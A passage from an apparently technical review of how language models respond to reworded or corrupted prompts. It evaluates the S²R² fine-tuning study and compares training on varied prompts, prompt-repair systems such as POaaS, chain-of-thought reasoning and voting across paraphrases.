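S²R² reduced the risk by 42% in one test and 21% in the other. R3F did much worse than both other methods, with risks of 0.577 and 0.628. On PubMed, S²R² roughly halved the inconsistency after typos and synonyms. On CNN/DailyMail, about nine tenths of its advantage in consistency came from paraphrases.

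Li and colleagues appear to have swapped the columns for edit rate and inconsistency in their figures for single edits. For example, the values for S²R² on PubMed under "edit rate" are 0.1014, 0.0918 and 0.3665, which average 0.1866, the printed average for inconsistency. The averages are under the correct headings, and the risks are consistent with them, so the swap doesn't affect the main result. SMART's value for synonyms on PubMed is printed as 0.3943, but only 0.1943 fits its average.

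Much of S²R²'s advantage arises because SMART became less stable on unfamiliar text. SMART's inconsistency rose from 0.182 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.333 on PubMed, while S²R²'s fell from 0.196 to 0.187. The norm penalty should produce this pattern if a smaller adapter keeps a model closer to its pretrained state. BART was pretrained to restore damaged text, so staying close to that state could itself protect against typos and missing words. The transfer result therefore supports S²R² as a whole, but it may be only weak evidence that segment-level training helps.

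The test is also narrow, since it covers only BART, apparently with the same trained adapters as the within-dataset tests, because the KL values are identical. Moving to another dataset is easier than moving to another task, because the model is still writing summaries. Without clean ROUGE scores, readers can't tell whether the BART model trained on news wrote useful summaries of biomedical articles or only stable ones.

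### Which part of S²R² helps?

Li and colleagues did not test the drift loss and the norm penalty separately, but they list both tests as future work. Their plots show that S²R²'s adapters stay smaller than the baselines' during training, but not which term is responsible. *PACE* (2024) adds a consistency penalty to fine-tuning and gives a theoretical argument that such a penalty alone keeps a model close to its pretrained state. The drift loss may therefore have contributed to the smaller adapters, and the norm penalty to the lower drift.

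The measures also do not test the central claim that S²R² protects names, numbers and conclusions. Whole-summary scores barely change when these details are wrong, so a model could have a lower risk and still get more numbers wrong.

Li and colleagues also do not test against PPCL, the 2024 method that penalises differences between predictions for real rewordings, though they cite it as an example of sequence-level consistency. It would be a more natural baseline than SMART and R3F, which date from 2019 and 2020 and use noise that only loosely resembles a real edit. Flip-Flop Consistency, by Hejabi and colleagues, would be harder to include because it relies on a majority vote over short answers, and two summaries are rarely identical.

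The paper also does not say whether SMART and R3F were trained on the perturbed articles. S²R²'s training data includes a perturbed version of each article. If the baselines were trained only on the originals, the comparison mixes the effect of segment-level training with the effect of training on edited text.

### How much seeing varied wordings achieves on its own

That second effect can be large. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared sequence-level methods with plain training on varied prompts. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, with 5 to 15 prompt templates each. One model saw a single template per training dataset. Others saw many templates, either shuffled together or with only one template in each batch (the group of examples used for one update). The sequence-level methods, PPCL and Yan and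 colleagues' contrastive method CoIN, added their own penalties.

The table shows the ROUGE-L score with the worst template, where higher is better.

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.210 | 0.519 |
| Many templates, shuffled | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.310 | 0.458 |
| Many templates, one per batch | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.363 | 0.493 |
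| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.480 | 0.316 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.302 | 0.530 |

For three of the four models, varied templates raised the worst score considerably, and neither penalty did better than the best arrangement of templates. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, varied templates lowered the worst score, and CoIN had the highest worst score. PPCL did best on that model when measured by whether the model ranked the correct option first. The penalties can therefore help, but not reliably. With every method, a gap of 40% to 57% of performance remained between the best and worst templates.

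Sadrieh and Štefánik also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions for different templates, which is what PPCL tries to reduce. For Llama 3.2 1B, these were the values at the end of the prompt:

| Training | Familiar datasets | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| Many templates, shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

On familiar datasets, training on shuffled templates achieved most of the reduction without any penalty, and PPCL added a little more. On new tasks, both methods produced less consistent models than training on a single template did. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, PPCL was more consistent than single-template training on new tasks, but plain training on varied templates did about as well.

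These results are less favourable to PPCL than those of the original study, perhaps because Qiang and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks and kinds of edit. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune the strength of the PPCL penalty for the two larger models, or CoIN's settings for any model. Most of their tasks have short answers, so their results may not hold for summaries. Even so, the results mean that S²R² needs to outperform ordinary training on perturbed text, and Li and colleagues do not report that comparison.

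The transfer result for S²R² would be more impressive if it held up in such a test, since PPCL's consistency was weak on new material. As of October 2026, the study appears to have no newer version and no independent replication. Li and colleagues don't report the value of β, the weights of the loss terms or the rank of the adapters, so other researchers would have to guess these settings or wait for the code.

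### A fair comparison

A fair test would train every version of the model on the same original and perturbed articles, with reference summaries for both, and change one thing at a time.

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | How much comes from seeing perturbed articles |
| Cross-entropy and an average token penalty | Whether sequence-level consistency adds anything |
| Cross-entropy and a smooth maximum over tokens | Whether stressing the worst point helps without segments |
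| Cross-entropy and the segment drift loss | Whether segments improve on tokens |
| Cross-entropy and the norm penalty | Whether a small adapter is enough |
| Full S²R² | Whether the two added terms work better together |

Each version would need to be trained several times and scored with ROUGE-L on the original articles, and the names, numbers and conclusions that change after an edit would need to be counted. Comparing the token and segment versions would answer the question most directly. BART-base has only about 140 million parameters, so a first round would take fairly little compute, but Mistral's results suggest that success with a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

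## What helps without retraining the model?

People who use a model through a company's service usually can't retrain it, but they can repair the prompt, ask the model to reason before it answers, or take a vote among its answers to several wordings. Repair works well for typos and less well for replaced words. Reasoning makes answers more accurate but hardly less sensitive to wording. Voting makes answers more consistent, but it can't correct an error that most wordings produce. As Sadrieh and Štefánik point out, such remedies add work each time someone uses the model, whereas training makes the model itself more resistant.

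### Asking the model to repair the prompt

The simplest fix is to have the model correct the prompt before it answers. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested this with Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. They corrupted only the instruction, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text", and did not change the texts to be classified. In the correction prompt, they warned the model that the instruction might contain deliberate changes, gave three examples of corrections, and listed words to keep, such as the labels "positive" and "negative".

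The table compares this with other methods. The middle columns give the performance drop rate, where lower is better.

| Method | Letter edits | Word replacements | Accuracy with clean instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.077 | 0.174 | 80.1% |
| One repair | 0.016 | 0.130 | 80.0% |
| Up to five repairs in a row | 0.015 | 0.125 | 80.0% |
| Repeated repair by a fine-tuned model | 0.030 | 0.072 | 79.1% |
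| Vote over five repaired versions | 0.037 | 0.130 | 80.0% |
| Training to align hidden states | 0.053 | 0.113 | 79.8% |
| Substituting more predictable words | 0.110 | 0.182 | 79.3% |

One repair removed 79% of the loss from letter edits but only 25% of the loss from word replacements. A misspelt word usually keeps enough letters to identify it, while a replacement may give no clue to the original word. Some replacements also changed the meaning. In one example in the repair prompt, "the given sentences" had become "the offered penalty", because "penalty" is a synonym for another sense of "sentence".

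The fine-tuned model removed 59% of the loss from word replacements, but its training data included edits made by the same software as the test edits. Substituting more predictable words lowered performance further, probably because a more fluent instruction is not necessarily closer to what the writer meant. Agrawal and colleagues searched for the edits that did the most harm, so the ranking of methods could differ for everyday mistakes.

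Repairing an instruction takes little compute when it applies to thousands of texts, because the model repairs it only once. Voting across five versions of the instruction requires five answers for every text, and it still did worse than a single repair on letter edits. All five versions came from the same damaged instruction, so they could contain the same misreading of it.

### Limits on how far a repair can go

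A repair can also change what a prompt asks. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS* (Prompt Optimization as a Service), describe a system for small models on phones and similar devices that tries to prevent this. It works in five steps:

1. Simple rules score the prompt for typos, completeness, fluency and clarity. If the scores are good, the prompt goes to the model unchanged.
2. Otherwise, the system calls one or more helper models. A Cleaner corrects typos and grammar, a Paraphraser makes the wording clearer, and a Fact-Adder supplies up to three short facts.
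3. A guard model checks each result for added or lost content.
4. Software measures how far each edit has moved from the original wording and rejects it if the distance is too large.
5. The system combines the remaining edits, or uses the original prompt if none remain.

The helpers are LoRA adapters, so someone has to train them, but the model that answers the question stays the same.

The distance in step 4 is

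D = 1 − (0.5 × character match + 0.3 × sequence overlap + 0.2 × word overlap)

Sequence overlap covers three-character strings and pairs of neighbouring words. Word overlap gives stop words less weight. The limit is 0.15 for the Cleaner and 0.08 for the Paraphraser, with an overall limit of 0.18 for prompts that were already clean. The Cleaner and Paraphraser limits rise for prompts with many typos or unclear wording.

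A further check looks for numbers, quotations, web and email addresses, and names of at least two capitalised words. If fewer than 80% of these items survive, the system adds a penalty to D:

penalty = 0.2 × (1 − share of items that survive)

The note about Mrs Lee has two such items, "Mrs Lee" and "2019". Changing the year to 2016 gives a D of about 0.07 and a penalty of 0.10, so the total of 0.17 exceeds both helpers' normal limits. Deleting "not" from "She is not taking aspirin" keeps both items and gives a D of 0.04 to 0.06, depending on whether "not" counts as a stop word. That is below even the Paraphraser's limit, so only the guard model could stop it. A prompt with five items can lose one without any penalty, because 80% survive, so the system could accept a changed dose in a longer note.

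Shim and colleagues tested POaaS on reasoning, arithmetic and common-sense questions, with 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model and prompts | Without POaaS | With POaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original prompts | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 15% of words deleted | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original prompts | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15% of words deleted | 45.6% | 52.8% |

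For the smaller model, POaaS recovered 7.4 of the 23.5 points lost to deletion. Full recovery may be impossible, because random deletion can remove a number or a "not" that no helper could guess. At 10% deletion, the Cleaner alone produced 5.8 of the 7.0 points gained. On original prompts, most of the gain came from the extra information the Fact-Adder supplied rather than from resistance to wording. Without the Fact-Adder, the smaller model gained only 0.5 points. POaaS also improved accuracy when words were replaced with unrelated ones, but those edits change the prompt's meaning.

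The scoring rules in the paper's appendix don't explain these results. The Cleaner runs only when the typo score exceeds 0.30, and one misspelling adds 0.04, so a single typo is never enough. Deleting whole words creates no misspellings, and the other warning signs add at most 0.18. The system should leave any prompt that scores below 0.20 unchanged, including those whose only errors are deleted words. The system in the tests probably used different rules, or its patterns for misspellings also match ordinary words.

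On average, POaaS added 0.95 seconds, 1.4 helper calls and 48 prompt tokens per question. Three older methods that search for a better general instruction added 2,840 to 4,180 tokens and lowered accuracy. However, their designers intended them for large models, and Shim and colleagues had the small model run the search as well.

### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought could help a model work out what a damaged prompt means before it answers. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on Brittlebench's six multiple-choice benchmarks, damaging the prompts with typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces between words.

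| Prompting | Original accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Loss in points | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 | 35% |
| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 | 34% |

Reasoning reduced the 2.79-point loss by 0.41 points, or 15%, though Romanou and colleagues call it a 17% reduction. The difference is statistically significant but very small in practice. The last column, calculated from their accuracy figures, suggests that reasoning gave little protection against the edits themselves. They increased the number of wrong answers by about a third with or without reasoning, and the loss was smaller mainly because the model made fewer errors to begin with.

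In a comparison across 83,870 questions, reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers but also made 1,454 correct answers wrong. It helped little on MathQA and TruthfulQA.

The comparison excludes questions where software could not find the model's answer, so unreadable answers can't have caused the loss of 2.79 points. The loss is therefore evidence that sensitivity is more than a scoring problem.

Reasoning may fail to help because the edits damage the reasoning too. GPT-5 rated the quality of the written reasoning from 0 to 100, and the edits lowered the average rating by two to three points. Correct answers tended to have higher-rated reasoning, but GPT-5 saw the correct answer when it rated the reasoning, and it may not have fully followed its instructions to ignore whether the model was right.

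Reasoning before answering needs no extra calls, but it makes the output longer. A model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning before a one-token answer produces about 200 times as much output, which raises the price and the waiting time.

### Voting across paraphrases

In self-consistency, a model solves the same problem many times, and the most common answer is used as the final answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, introduced SCoP, which spreads the attempts over several wordings of the problem. They compared 40 solutions to the original problem with 40 divided among up to eight paraphrases written by the same model. The only extra computation in SCoP was writing the paraphrases.

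One problem shows why paraphrasing can help. Jenna has four roommates, the monthly electricity bill is $100, and the model must work out how much each roommate pays per year. With the original wording, 80% of GPT-3.5's solutions gave $300, which splits the bill four ways and leaves out Jenna. When a paraphrase said that Jenna shares the apartment "with 4 other people", 95% gave the correct answer, $240. Sampling more solutions to the original wording would have reinforced the wrong answer.

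With eight paraphrases, SCoP beat ordinary self-consistency on all four mathematics benchmarks for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Seven of the eight gains were between 0.5 and 3.0 percentage points. Each benchmark had at most 300 problems, so none of these seven gains would be convincing alone, but their agreement is some evidence of a real benefit. In the eighth comparison, Llama 2's accuracy on competition problems rose from 10.5% to 28.1%. A single paraphrase already reached 24.6%, so voting across paraphrases explains little of that gain.

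In the other seven comparisons, a single paraphrase did worse than the original, by 2.4 to 7.7 points. Zhou and colleagues explain that good paraphrases concentrate the votes on one answer, while bad ones usually scatter them. Suppose each of eight paraphrases gets five solutions. If three wordings always produce the right answer, it receives 15 votes. The right answer wins if the other 25 votes are spread over ten wrong answers, with two or three each, but loses if they all go to the same wrong answer.

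Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in a larger, more recent study, *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, with one answer per wording and no random sampling, and checked the paraphrases with a language-model judge and two-way entailment. Voting across the wordings was less accurate than using the original wording alone in 39 of 52 comparisons, more accurate in eight and equal in five. Accuracy fell by about one point on average.

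The original wording may be an unfair standard, however, because models may have seen well-known benchmark questions during training. On GSM8K, the average paraphrase scored 5.2 points below the original wording, and voting cut that loss to 1.3 points.

On the factual benchmarks, the study votes on the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so different wrong answers count together. This makes it harder for the right answer to win than if the vote were on the answers themselves. For example, if three wordings lead to the right city and four lead to four different wrong ones, "incorrect" wins, even though the right city is the most common answer. Faghih and colleagues also report that a simple self-paraphrasing strategy recovered some correct answers, so their results don't rule out a benefit from combining wordings.

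Voting can quickly increase the number of model calls. *TATRA* (2026) has the model answer the original prompt and n paraphrases, repeats the procedure r times and takes a vote. With four paraphrases and three repetitions, that is 15 answers, plus the calls that write the paraphrases. Like Flip-Flop Consistency, voting works better for short answers than for summaries.

### When most wordings share the same error

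Voting over the labels from several prompts can increase agreement. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), GPT-4o mini labelled text using differently worded but equivalent prompts. Agreement rose from 0.71 with single prompts to about 0.95 with votes over ten prompts, though according to the study, voting does not necessarily make the labels more correct.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a majority vote becomes reliable as it grows: each voter must be right more than half the time, and their errors must be independent. The result concerns committees of models, but the same reasoning applies to wordings. If each of n wordings is right with probability p, and n is odd, the probability of a correct majority is

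P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n wordings. With nine wordings, P is 90% when p is 0.7 and 27% when p is 0.4.

An average accuracy of 70% doesn't show whether voting across wordings will help. If the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, independently for each wording, a majority vote over nine wordings raises accuracy to about 90%. If it answers the same 70% of questions correctly under every wording and always gets the rest wrong, voting leaves accuracy at 70%.

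In practice, some errors change with the prompt and some persist. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call an error "prompt-agnostic" if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer at least 80% of the time. They varied the prompt's structure, for example by shuffling the answer options. Three older models changed their answers on 18% to 23% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 50% to 56% of questions in Med-HALT, a medical benchmark. Accuracy was low on both, so many TruthfulQA errors were stable and a majority vote across prompt versions would have preserved them.

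One Med-HALT question is about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed, while the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Taking a majority vote across the orderings might help the first model, but it would make the second model's dangerous answer look certain.

Taking more samples doesn't remove an error that comes from the question itself. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this for rough numerical estimates. When N estimates have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth about as much as averaging

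N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With 30 estimates and a correlation of 0.92, the result is 1.08, so the other 29 add almost nothing. These were repeated answers to the same prompt, and paraphrases could be less strongly correlated.

Combining answers from different models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on one set of benchmarks, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

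Measuring how much a model's answers vary across paraphrases still helps identify wrong ones. A system could send questions with split votes to a person instead of accepting the majority answer. This would not catch the tetracycline error, because catching it requires checking the answer against a medical source.
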